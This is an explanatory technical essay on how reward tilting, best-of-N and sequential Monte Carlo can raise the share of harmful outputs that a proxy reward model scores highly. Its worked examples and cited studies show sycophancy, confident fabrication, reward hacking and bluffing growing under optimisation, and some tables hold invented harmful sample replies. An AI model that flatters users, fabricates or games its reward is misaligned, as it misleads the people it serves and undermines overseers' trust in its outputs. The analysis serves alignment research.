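# When a Base Model's Harmful Outputs Also Earn High Proxy Reward

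## What does it mean to tilt a language model toward reward?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Reward tilting raises the probability of responses that a second model, the reward model, scores high and lowers the probability of those it scores low. Developers tilt language models, either in training or during text generation, to make them more helpful and less harmful. Tilting reduces harmful responses that get low scores, but it can make harmful responses that get high scores more common.

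### The base distribution and the reward model

The base distribution is the set of probabilities that a language model gives to possible responses before any reward affects them. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A "base" model here may be only pretrained, meaning it has learned to continue text from a large corpus, or it may also be instruction-tuned, meaning developers have trained it further to answer requests. An instruction-tuned model usually produces fewer openly harmful responses to begin with.

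A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers usually train it to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes. A general language model can also score responses when prompted to, and researchers then call it a judge.

The number is a proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, the quality people actually want, which is usually too expensive to measure for every response. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give an example of how far the two can differ. They had a judge score clinical notes for completeness. In one consultation, the clinician said only that the patient's vital signs looked completely normal, but the model's note recorded exact readings, including a blood pressure of 120/80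 and a heart rate of 72. The judge gave the note 18 out of 18. A stronger model, used as the reference, rated the note's quality at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted six invented values.

Errors like this matter more as selection gets stricter, because the highest-scoring response out of many tends to be one whose score is too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

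### The tilted distribution

Write x for the prompt and y for a complete response. The tilted distribution is

p(y|x) ∝ p_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x,y))

Here p_base(y|x) is the base probability of the response, r(x,y) is its reward, and β is the tilt strength. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": to get actual probabilities, one divides by a constant Z(x), the sum of the right-hand side over all possible responses. At β = 0 nothing changes. At β = 1 each extra point of reward multiplies a response's weight by about 2.7, and at β = 3 by about 20. As β grows without limit, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring responses that the base distribution contains. (Some papers, Korbak and colleagues' among them, write exp(r/β) instead, so that a small β means a strong tilt.)

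The formula is also the solution to a standard problem in reinforcement learning, the family of methods that train a model by scoring its outputs. The problem is to find the distribution q with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base distribution:

average reward under q − (1/β) · KL(q ‖ p_base)

KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. KL(q ‖ p_base) is the average of log(q/p_base) over responses drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Substituting the definition of the tilted distribution p shows that, for any q, the objective equals

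(1/β) · log Z − (1/β) · KL(q ‖ p)

The first term does not depend on q, and the second lowers the total unless q equals p, so the tilted distribution is the unique optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states this identity, which also shows that any imperfectly trained model falls short of the optimum in proportion to its KL divergence from the tilted distribution.

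Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference. The base distribution is the prior, exp(β · r) is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior, which is the base model updated on the assumption that its output is good according to the reward. They use this to separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it, since each can go wrong independently. Harmful responses with high rewards are a fault in the target, so a better training algorithm or sampler will reproduce the fault more faithfully rather than fix it.

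### How closely training reaches the target

KL-penalised reinforcement learning and decoding (choosing text at generation time without changing the model's weights) can both target the tilted distribution, so results about one are relevant to the other, but only to the extent that training reaches that target. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that PPO, a widely used training algorithm, approximates the tilted distribution when it runs near convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. They list the assumption of exact optimisation as a limitation of their analysis.

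Nobody can compute the KL divergence over all possible responses, so training code estimates it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) found that most common ways of doing this push the model in a biased direction. These include the version popularised by GRPO, another widely used algorithm, so training with it does not optimise the intended objective. In one other variant, the penalty's expected effect on the weights is zero.

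Some training drops the KL penalty on purpose. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes pure reward maximisation as a common approach for tasks with checkable answers. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimum then puts all its probability on the top-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie. This optimum is not a tilted distribution at any finite β. Developers can still stop training early, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping at a chosen KL distance. So I expect the direction of an effect found in a trained model to carry over to decoding, but its size to carry over much less reliably.

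### How samplers approach it

Best-of-N is the simplest approximation. It draws N complete responses from the base distribution, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues show that this also reweights the base distribution. If U is the share of base responses that score no higher than a given response, best-of-N multiplies that response's probability by roughly N · U^(N−1). This factor depends on the response's rank, whereas the tilt depends on the size of its reward. The conventional formula for the KL divergence from the base distribution is log N − (N−1)/N, which gives about 0.19 for N = 2 and 8.0 for N = 8,192. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under stated assumptions, best-of-N comes close to the KL-constrained optimum in the limit. There is no general guarantee for a fixed N. In an example with three possible outputs,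 *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) finds best-of-N well away from the tilted distribution until N reaches about 50. The two can still behave alike in practice. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) applied both to the same pools of 8,192 responses per prompt, with a large reward model standing in for the true reward. Under both methods, the best achievable true reward grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

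Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) adjusts the sampling while the response is still being written. The reward model scores finished responses, but a language model writes one token at a time, and choosing each token exactly as the tilted distribution requires would mean summing over every possible continuation. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to avoid that sum. The sampler keeps several partial responses, called particles, and adds a token to each. It then weights the particles and redraws the set in proportion to the weights, so that promising partial responses get copied and poor ones drop out. The weights come from a "twist function", a learned estimate of how well the response is likely to score once complete. At the last token, the actual reward replaces the estimate. More particles bring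 the result closer to the tilted distribution, and a good twist function reduces the number needed.

A better sampler finds text that scores higher on whatever the reward favours. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) reports that, on 82 programming problems, best-of-N and a plain reward-guided SMC stopped improving early as computation grew, while an SMC method that looks ahead to likely completions kept improving. Zhao and colleagues used the same kind of method to draw undesirable outputs from a pretrained model for safety testing, changing only the function that scores the text.

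### What tilting can and cannot change

A response with zero base probability stays at zero because the tilt only multiplies probabilities. But exact zeros are rare. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that language models usually give every token some probability, though the probability of a particular long sequence can be extremely small. Tilting also never removes a response completely, because exp(β · r) is never zero for a finite reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states this as a formal corollary. Complete removal requires another method, such as a filter that discards every response containing a forbidden word.

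Best-of-N also cannot return a response that it did not draw, so it can raise a response's probability at most N-fold. With N = 100, a one-in-a-million response has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being returned, however high its reward.

Now compare two responses to the same prompt. The constant Z cancels, which leaves

p(y₁|x) / p(y₂|x) = [p_base(y₁|x) / p_base(y₂|x)] · exp(β · (r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)))

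Tilting multiplies the odds of one output over another by exp(β × the reward difference), so harm can affect the change in odds only through the reward.

Dandapanthula and colleagues ran an experiment in which this arithmetic is easy to see. They put trivia questions to the model Qwen3.8-27B, already tuned to follow instructions, with a user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer. They allowed only two outputs, the correct answer and the user's, and so could compute the tilt exactly. The judge had instructions to reward agreement with the user. The wrong answer's average probability then rose with β as follows:

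| Tilt strength β | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 3.1% |
| 1 | 6.4% |
| 2 | 12.6% |
| 4 | 37.7% |
| 8 | 89.5% |

The odds of a wrong answer rose about nineteenfold between β = 0 and β = 4. Under the formula, that increase corresponds to a reward difference of roughly 0.74, which is plausible because the judge was told to give 1 for agreement and 0 for a polite correction. The researchers built this bias in, so the experiment measures the effect of tilting when the bias is present, not how common the bias is.

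We can see the general problem if we sort responses by harm and by reward. Suppose a user asks, "Bleach and vinegar together make a stronger cleaner, right?" and, for simplicity, that the model has only four possible replies. The replies, probabilities and rewards are invented.

| Group | Reply | Reward | Base | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, high reward | "Please don't mix them: together they give off chlorine gas. Use one on its own." | 2 | 50% | 83.0% | 90.8% |
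| Harmful, high reward | "Great thinking! Together they cut through grime better than either one alone." | 2 | 5% | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| Harmless, low reward | "no. gas." | 0 | 35% | 7.9% | 0.2% |
| Harmful, low reward | "Sure, mix them. Who cares what you breathe in." | −1 | 10% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |

The tilt cuts the total share of harmful replies from 15% to about 9%. The rude harmful reply almost disappears, but the share of the friendly one nearly doubles. The friendly harmful reply has the same reward as the good reply, so the odds between them stay at 1 to 10 however large β becomes. If its reward were 2.5 instead of 2, its share at β = 3 would be about 31%. Changing β can't fix this, because a weaker tilt brings back the low-reward replies and a stronger one maintains or increases the share of the friendly harmful reply. Only a change in the reward or the base distribution can make that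 reply less likely relative to the good one.

"High reward" is relative here, because a response gains probability when its exp(β · r) is above the average of exp(β · r) over the base distribution. The reward needed for this rises with β. Whether a whole behaviour becomes more common depends on how it covaries with the reward across the base distribution.

Ordinary checks can easily miss the harmful, high-reward group. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a simple case in which bad responses have a small total base probability ε and the judge scores them higher than good ones by a margin γ. Bad responses make up half of the tilted distribution once β reaches (1/γ) · log((1−ε)/ε). With ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, that happens at β ≈ 6.9. But if a bad response deserves a score one point below a good one, the judge's average error on samples from the base distribution is only 0.002, and a hundred of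 those samples would most likely include no bad responses.

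## When does tilting make a harmful behaviour more common, and which behaviour comes first?

Tilting makes a behaviour more common when the responses that show it have a higher average weight exp(β · r) than the base model's responses overall. Shapira and colleagues express this as an exact formula, which can be derived in a few lines.

### The exact condition

Let g equal 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of g is the behaviour's frequency. Write E for an average over the base distribution. Tilting multiplies each response's probability by exp(β · r)/Z, where Z = E[exp(β · r)], so the frequency after tilting is

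E[g · exp(β · r)] / Z

To find the change, subtract the base frequency E[g], written as E[g] · Z / Z so that both terms have the same denominator:

change = (E[g · exp(β · r)] − E[g] · E[exp(β · r)]) / Z = Cov(g, exp(β · r)) / Z

Covariance is positive when above-average values of one quantity tend to go with above-average values of the other. Z is always positive, so the behaviour becomes more common exactly when its covariance with the weight is positive. This result, Theorem 1 in the paper, holds at every β, and also when g is a graded score, such as how strongly a response endorses the user's view.

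The result for a set of prompts is the average of the right-hand side, with each prompt's covariance divided by its own Z. Corollary 1 applies this to prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Sycophancy rises across these prompts if and only if the average is positive, so it can rise overall even if it falls on most of them.

For a yes-or-no behaviour the formula simplifies. Let p be the behaviour's base frequency, m₁ the average of exp(β · r) among responses that show it, and m₀ the average among those that don't. Then E[g · exp(β · r)] = p · m₁ and Z = p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀. Substituting these gives Corollary 2:

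change = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

The averages m₁ and m₀ are exponential moments. Restated, the result is that tilting multiplies the odds of the behaviour by m₁/m₀.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model shows the behaviour half the time and close to zero when it nearly always or nearly never does. Shapira and colleagues point out that tilting has almost nothing to amplify when the model is confident of the answer whatever the user believes. This holds for a moderate tilt, but a strong one can still make the behaviour common, because the odds grow by a factor of m₁/m₀ however small p is.

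When β is small, exp(β · r) is close to 1 + β · r. The exponential moments then differ by about β times the difference in average reward, and Z is close to 1:

change ≈ β · p(1 − p) · (mean reward gap)

By Theorem 2, if the covariance between the behaviour and the reward itself is positive on average over the prompts, there is some β₀ below which every tilt makes the behaviour more common. The theorem doesn't give the size of β₀, which also depends on the reward model's units, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. The same paper traces positive gaps to human preference labels, looks for them in public reward models and derives a penalty that cancels their effect.

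### The same rule for best-of-N

Best-of-N replaces the exponential weight with N · U^(N−1), where U is the response's reward quantile, as before. The factor arises because any of the N draws can win, and the other N − 1 must then all score lower. If no two responses tie, the argument used for the tilt gives Theorem 3:

change = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Unlike the formula for the tilt, which training may only approach, this one describes the actual sampler exactly.

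At N = 2, the formula gives a change of 2p(1 − p) · (a − ½), where a is the probability that a random response with the behaviour outscores a random response without it. The behaviour therefore becomes more common if it wins more than half of these comparisons. A weak tilt instead makes it more common if responses with the behaviour have a higher average reward than those without it, so the two methods can have opposite effects. Suppose that agreement with a user's mistake always scores 1, while corrections score 0 in 95% of cases and 30 in the other 5%. Agreement wins 95% of the comparisons, so best-of-2 makes it more common. But corrections have the higher average, 1.5, so a weak tilt makes agreement rarer.

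### A worked example with five kinds of response

The following numbers are invented. They describe a model that answers factual questions from users who have already suggested an answer. To keep the arithmetic simple, every response of a given kind has the same reward.

| Kind of response | Reward | Base | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.0 | 60% | 57.6% | 42.9% | 13.5% |
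| Admission of ignorance | 0 | 15% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Confident fabrication | 1.5 | 15% | 23.8% | 29.2% | 25.0% |
| Flattering agreement | 2.0 | 5% | 13.1% | 26.4% | 61.5% |
| Abuse | −2.0 | 5% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| All harmful responses | | 25% | 37.1% | 55.6% | 86.4% |

Each entry is the base share times exp(β × reward), divided by the sum of these products. At β = 1, for example, flattery's product is 0.05 × 7.39 = 0.369 and the sum is 2.829, so its entry is 13.1%.

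Abuse almost disappears at β = 1, so someone who checked only for abuse would conclude that tilting had worked. The share of correct answers also rises slightly at first, reaching about 62% near β = 0.35, before fabrication and flattery start to replace them. Over the same range, total harm rises from 25% to about 27%.

Harmful responses have a mean reward of 0.9 and harmless ones 0.8, a gap of only 0.1, so the small-β formula predicts that harm will rise by 1.9 percentage points at β = 1. The actual rise is 12.1 points. The formula underestimates it because abuse, which scores low, pulls down the harmful average. An exponential weight can't fall below zero, so once the tilt has suppressed abuse, its low score no longer offsets the high scores of fabrication and flattery.

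A harsher penalty for abuse makes this problem worse. If abuse scored −6 instead of −2, harmful responses would score 0.1 on average, well below the harmless ones. Total harm would dip to about 24.4% near β = 0.1, but it would pass 25% again before β = 0.3 and reach 37% at β = 1, almost the same as when abuse scores −2. The average score of harmful responses is therefore a poor guide when the category mixes behaviours that the reward model scores very differently, and it is safer to measure each behaviour separately.

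Best-of-N returns flattery whenever at least one of the N draws is flattering, which has probability 1 − 0.95^N. It returns a fabrication when no draw is flattering but at least one is a fabrication, which has probability 0.95^N − 0.80^N.

| Kind of response | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 60% | 40.8% | 2.8% | under 0.1% |
| Confident fabrication | 15% | 40.5% | 41.2% | 3.8% |
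| Flattering agreement | 5% | 18.5% | 56.0% | 96.2% |

Fabrication becomes more common under best-of-N than under any tilt, where it never gets much above 30%. It beats a correct answer by only half a point of reward, but best-of-N always selects the higher-scoring answer, however small the margin. The collapse of correct answers by N = 16 is also steeper than one should expect in practice, because real reward distributions overlap and some correct answers would outscore some flattering ones.

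A fair way to compare the two methods is to match them by KL divergence from the base distribution. Best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.48, and the tilt at β = 2 has 0.46. They produce similar amounts of harm, 59% for best-of-4 and 56% for the tilt, but best-of-4 produces more fabrication and the tilt produces more flattery.

The usual formula for the divergence, log N − (N−1)/N, would have given 0.64 for best-of-4. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true value can lie arbitrarily far below it. With two equally likely outputs, for instance, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula's value grows without limit as N increases. In the five-class example, the divergence levels off at log 20, about 3.0, once best-of-N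 returns flattery almost every time. So a large N doesn't always mean a large shift, and we can't use the formula to find which β a given N corresponds to.

### Which behaviour comes first?

In the example, either flattery or fabrication can claim to come first, depending on what "first" means. The answer follows from a lemma that Shapira and colleagues use to prove Theorem 2. As β increases, a behaviour's frequency changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward under the current tilted distribution. For one class of responses, this rate is

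(current share) × (average reward of the class − average reward overall)

Both averages use the distribution as tilted so far. Evolutionary biologists call this a replicator equation, in which a type spreads at a rate proportional to its current share times how far its fitness exceeds the average.

Dividing by the current share gives relative growth, which depends only on reward, so the behaviour with the highest mean reward multiplies fastest at the start. In the example, the base distribution's average reward is 0.825, so flattery initially grows at a rate of 1.175 per unit of β and fabrication at 0.675. By β = 1, flattery has more than doubled and fabrication has grown by a little over half.

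A behaviour's absolute growth also depends on its base share. Fabrication starts three times as common as flattery, so its share initially grows faster, by 0.101 per unit of β compared with 0.059 for flattery. A user of a weakly tilted model would mostly notice more fabrication. Flattery's total gain overtakes fabrication's just below β = 1.2, and flattery becomes the more common of the two at β ≈ 2.2. Fabrication keeps growing until the average reward of the tilted distribution reaches fabrication's reward of 1.5, near β = 2.5. It then declines because flattery has raised the average above 1.5, even though fabrication still scores better than a correct answer.

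Under a very strong tilt, the behaviour that includes the highest-scoring responses takes over, even if those responses are rare and the behaviour's mean reward is low. A small base share only delays this. If flattery started at 0.05% instead of 5%, with correct answers making up the difference, it would still be only about 1.5% of responses at β = 4 and would pass half near β = 11.4.

Flattery has both the highest mean reward and the highest maximum reward in the example only because every response within a class scores the same. Suppose instead that one fabrication in a thousand is so fluent and detailed that it scores 4. These make up 0.015% of base responses and raise the average reward of fabrications from 1.5 to 1.5025. At β = 2, fabrication's share is 32% rather than 29%, a difference that is easy to overlook. At β = 4, fabrication's share is 88%, and flattery's is 9% rather than 61%.

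This doesn't require unusual outliers. If the rewards within a class follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the exponential moment is exp(βμ + β²s²/2). The mean term grows with β and the variance term with β², so spread matters more as the tilt gets stronger. The average weight of a class with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 overtakes that of a class with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 at β ≈ 1.3. So if the reward model scores a behaviour inconsistently, the mean reward gap predicts the behaviour's growth under a weak tilt but may not predict it well under a strong one.

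### How a few high scores reverse the direction

The tail of the reward distribution can also determine whether tilting makes a behaviour more or less common. Shapira and colleagues prove this with an example in which responses that agree with the user always score 1. The others score 0, except for a fraction η that score R > 1. If η · R < 1, agreeing responses have the higher average reward, so a weak tilt makes them more common. But the average weight on agreeing responses, m₁, grows like exp(β), while the average weight on the others, m₀, eventually grows like η · exp(βR). A strong enough tilt therefore makes agreement rarer than in the base distribution.

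They also note that the reversal can go the other way, when the rare high scores are among the agreeing responses. That case is more dangerous. The next table shows both cases with invented numbers. Agreement has a base share of 20%, η is 1% and R is 3. The last column swaps the two groups' rewards, so corrections always score 1 and 1% of agreeing responses score 3.

| Tilt strength β | Share agreeing, if the rare high scores are corrections | Share agreeing, if the rare high scores are agreeing responses |
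|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 36% | 10% |
| 2 | 27% | 15% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 88% |

In the last column, a developer who tested the model at β = 1 would find that tilting had halved the rate of agreement with users' mistakes, but at β = 4 the rate is more than four times the base rate. The responses that cause this increase make up 0.2% of the base distribution, so a sample of 100 base responses would contain one less than a fifth of the time. Best-of-100 would therefore usually miss them and would not show how the tilted distribution behaves at β = 4.

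How far this can go depends on the tail of the reward model's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are common enough to make its exponential moments infinite, some policies perform arbitrarily well on the proxy, even after the KL penalty, while their true quality stays about the same as the base model's. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, the optimum under the penalty does improve true quality. Flattery and fabrication may well violate the independence condition even with light tails, because the reward model's error would be systematically larger on these kinds of bad responses.

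### Does the order carry over to training?

How often a model shows each behaviour before reinforcement learning can also help forecast the effects of training. *SimHack* (2026) forecasts when reward hacking, meaning high reward earned by exploiting flaws in the scoring, will become detectable. It uses samples from the model before this training to estimate how often it gives a correct, a hacking or some other response to each prompt. It then expresses these shares as log-odds and simulates how training shifts them. Under an exact tilt, the shift in log-odds between two classes with fixed rewards would be β times their reward difference. If the samples contain no hacking, the simulator assumes a small positive probability instead of zero, which is sensible because a rare behaviour can grow quickly.

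The factor p(1 − p) has a close counterpart in training. GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so it provides no training signal about a behaviour that all or none of the responses show. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) calculate that the expected push on a choice between two options is proportional to h(1 − h) times the gap in expected reward, where h is the probability of one of the options. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a practical example. The AI company Reflection wanted its model to admit ignorance more often, but the model rarely did so, and reinforcement learning had few such responses to reinforce. The company therefore first fine-tuned the model on a dataset in which 66% of the examples were admissions of ignorance.

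Unlike in the formula, a behaviour's rewards can change during training. Bottman and Oblomkov studied tasks with one verdict that nobody can check and another that needs proof. For instance, a model asked whether a program is correct can say "correct" and always collect a reward b, or say "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which earns r only if the input exposes a bug. On a buggy program, bluffing by saying "correct" earns b, while an honest attempt to expose the bug earns p · r on average, where p is the probability that the attempt succeeds. The mean-gap rule predicts that honesty survives when p · r/b is above 1.

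The rule worked well above that threshold. Across seven conditions covering logic puzzles, code and school mathematics, honesty did not collapse in any run that started above 1. The rule was less reliable just below 1. On the logic puzzles, with a ratio of 0.95, four runs with a real checker first slid towards bluffing and then recovered, ending 68–85% honest. Honesty collapsed in all four control runs, which rewarded honest attempts at random with the same average reward at the start. With a real checker, the model got better at the honest task, which raised the reward for honesty before bluffing had driven it out. Getting better at the task could not raise the reward in the control runs.

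The runs that started just above 1 also dipped towards bluffing, but for a different reason. Tilting adjusts the output distribution for each prompt separately, whereas training changes weights that all prompts share. As the model learned to say "correct" about correct programs, it also became more likely to say it about buggy ones. This effect faded as its verdicts on the correct programs stabilised. A large mean reward gap before training is therefore good evidence of which way a behaviour will eventually move, but when the gap is small, training can move the behaviour the opposite way for a while, or permanently.

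### Would sequential Monte Carlo favour these outputs early?

Because SMC copies and drops unfinished responses, it matters whether the opening words already reveal which responses will score well.

Zhao and colleagues show that, with the best possible twist function, the partial responses at every step follow the same distribution as the openings of responses drawn from the tilted distribution. This function gives each partial response a value proportional to the average of exp(β · r) over the base model's possible completions. Suppose that in the five-class example every flattering answer begins "You're right" and no other answer does. At β = 2, this opening would rise from 5% to 26% of the particles at the first round of copying, because 26% is flattery's share of the tilted distribution.

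An ideal sampler would therefore favour flattery early but end up with no more of it than the tilted distribution contains. It would also favour openings whose rewards vary. At β = 2, an opening that leads equally often to rewards of 0 and 2 gets 3.8 times the weight of one that always leads to a reward of 1, although both have the same average.

Any extra flattery or fabrication would have to come from an imperfect twist function combined with a limited number of particles. Imperfection is unavoidable, since computing the ideal function is intractable, as *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) notes. A common shortcut is to apply a reward model to the unfinished text. Evidence on how well this works is mixed:

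- *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) divided responses to 50 prompts into blocks of tokens. The correlation between partial and final reward was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third.
- *InCo-DPO* (2025) found a correlation of 0.81 between the reward of the first 100 tokens and that of the whole response. Some of the responses were shorter than 100 tokens, which inflates the figure because their two scores are identical.
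- *TreeBoN* (2024) scored prefixes one third of the length of the response and found barely any correlation with the final reward.

The reward models and prompts differed, which may explain some of the disagreement. There is also no theoretical reason to expect a consistent result. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained in the standard way on complete responses may give arbitrary scores to incomplete ones.

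The errors also vary in direction. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tested whether a score partway through a response equals the expected final score. It found that high partial scores tended to be followed by even higher final scores, so those partial scores were too low. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, found the opposite in mathematics. Their process reward model, a type trained to score individual steps of reasoning, rated partial solutions higher than their chance of success justified. The sampler then made too many copies of a few of them and discarded others that might have led to the right answer. Making the sampler commit later raised a small model's accuracy from 60.2% to 66.4% on 128 problems from the MATH500 benchmark.

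Overconfident early scores would be especially harmful if they favoured agreement or confidence. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) offers a hint of this. It had reward models score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing is, and the scores responded more strongly to a word's sentiment when that sentiment matched the question's framing. But these were complete answers, not the openings of longer ones, and answering a positive question with a positive word differs from agreeing with a mistake.

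It seems likely that SMC would copy agreeing and confident openings early whenever they predict high reward, and that with few particles it could return more flattery or fabrication than the tilted distribution contains. This is an inference, because none of these experiments measured flattery or fabrication under SMC. Giannone and colleagues tested mathematics, and Zhao and colleagues tested toxic text, reviews of varied sentiment and filling gaps in a text. As Zhao and colleagues stress, the final reward corrects the weights, but it can only do so for the particles that are left. If the sampler has already dropped every response that began by questioning the user's claim, it can't return a good correction, even if the reward model would have scored one higher. *Sampling for Quality* shows that estimating likely completions, rather than judging only the text so far, brings the intermediate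 weights closer to the final ones. That would reduce the risk of committing too early, but the sampler would still select the flattering answer if the reward model scores it higher once it is finished.

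## Why do reward models penalise some harmful outputs and approve others?

Reward models learn from raters' choices between two responses. If most raters notice a harm and dislike it, the model learns to score it low. If they miss the harm or like it, the comparisons don't teach the model to penalise it, and may teach it to score the harm higher.

### How comparisons become scores

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise comparisons from 1952, assumes that each response to a prompt has a score r and that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

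P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Developers train the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard loss, which training minimises on average over all the pairs:

log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is reversed. Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula shows what the scores mean:

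r₁ − r₂ = log(P / (1 − P))

The right-hand side is the log-odds that raters prefer y₁. It is 0 if they split evenly, 0.41 if 60% prefer y₁ and 3.9 if 98% do. Shapira and colleagues prove that the learned scores reproduce the raters' win rates exactly if the data is unlimited, the reward model is flexible enough, and some set of scores can reproduce those rates.

A tilt at β = 1 then multiplies the odds of one response over another by the odds that raters prefer it. If 75% of raters prefer a response, its odds over the alternative triple at β = 1 and increase ninefold at β = 2.

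Preference data record which response a rater chose but not why, so the reward combines what raters notice with what they like. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer the style of a harmful answer to that of a harmless one, and that anyone who notices the harm rejects it. If 90% notice, as they might with an insult, the harmful answer wins 7% of comparisons and scores 2.6 points lower. If only 20% notice, as they might with a false date, it wins 56% and scores 0.24 points higher. In this example, the harmful answer gets the higher reward whenever fewer than about 29% of raters notice the harm, even though all of them would reject it if they did.

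### What do raters notice?

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested which errors affect people's ratings. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 texts from 1 to 5. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A separate group marked which of ten kinds of error, if any, each text contained. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score.

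Refusing a reasonable request lowered raters' scores most. Factual errors and misstatements of the information in the prompt lowered them much less. Refusals are also easier to spot: raters' agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement. Less than 1% of the texts contained openly harmful content, so the experiment couldn't show how raters treat it.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked some of the texts themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was largest for authoritative texts. The crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that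 could be wrong.

Across the texts, assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68. That doesn't prove that an assertive tone raises ratings, since good texts may come across as more assertive. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. They call this finding preliminary because the two models differ in other ways too. These results don't show whether reward models penalise expressions of doubt.

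These results support the second half of the idea that raters penalise visible harms but miss those that need checking. People missed factual errors, especially those stated confidently. The better evidence on openly dangerous content comes from reward models.

### How well do reward models spot unsafe and false answers?

RewardBench 2 tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six domains, including 450 on safety and 475 on factuality. For each prompt in these two domains, the reward model scores four responses, only one of which is right. Its accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right response gets the highest score, so guessing would give 25%. The test resembles best-of-4 sampling, except that the researchers chose the four responses.

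The table shows results for four of the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list, with averages calculated from their figures. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are general language models used as judges.

| Model | Safety | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 84.6% |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 91.3% | 87.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 89.5% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.9% | 67.4% |
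| Average of all 21 | 92.4% | 76.7% |

All 21 models made more mistakes on factuality than on safety, about three times as many on average. They date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

Part of this difference comes from how the researchers built the two sets. In the safety set, each prompt has one response that declines the request, at least in part, and three that comply. For example, the correct response to a user who asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun is a refusal. A reward model that always scored refusals highest would therefore do well, and it could often identify them from the first sentence. In the factuality set, the errors are often subtle and deep in the text.

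The factuality set may be easier for reward models than ordinary use. For more than half of it, the researchers told language models to insert subtle errors. When they tried using only mistakes that models had made without being told to, reward models scored lower. Their accuracy on natural fabrications is therefore probably lower than the accuracy in the table.

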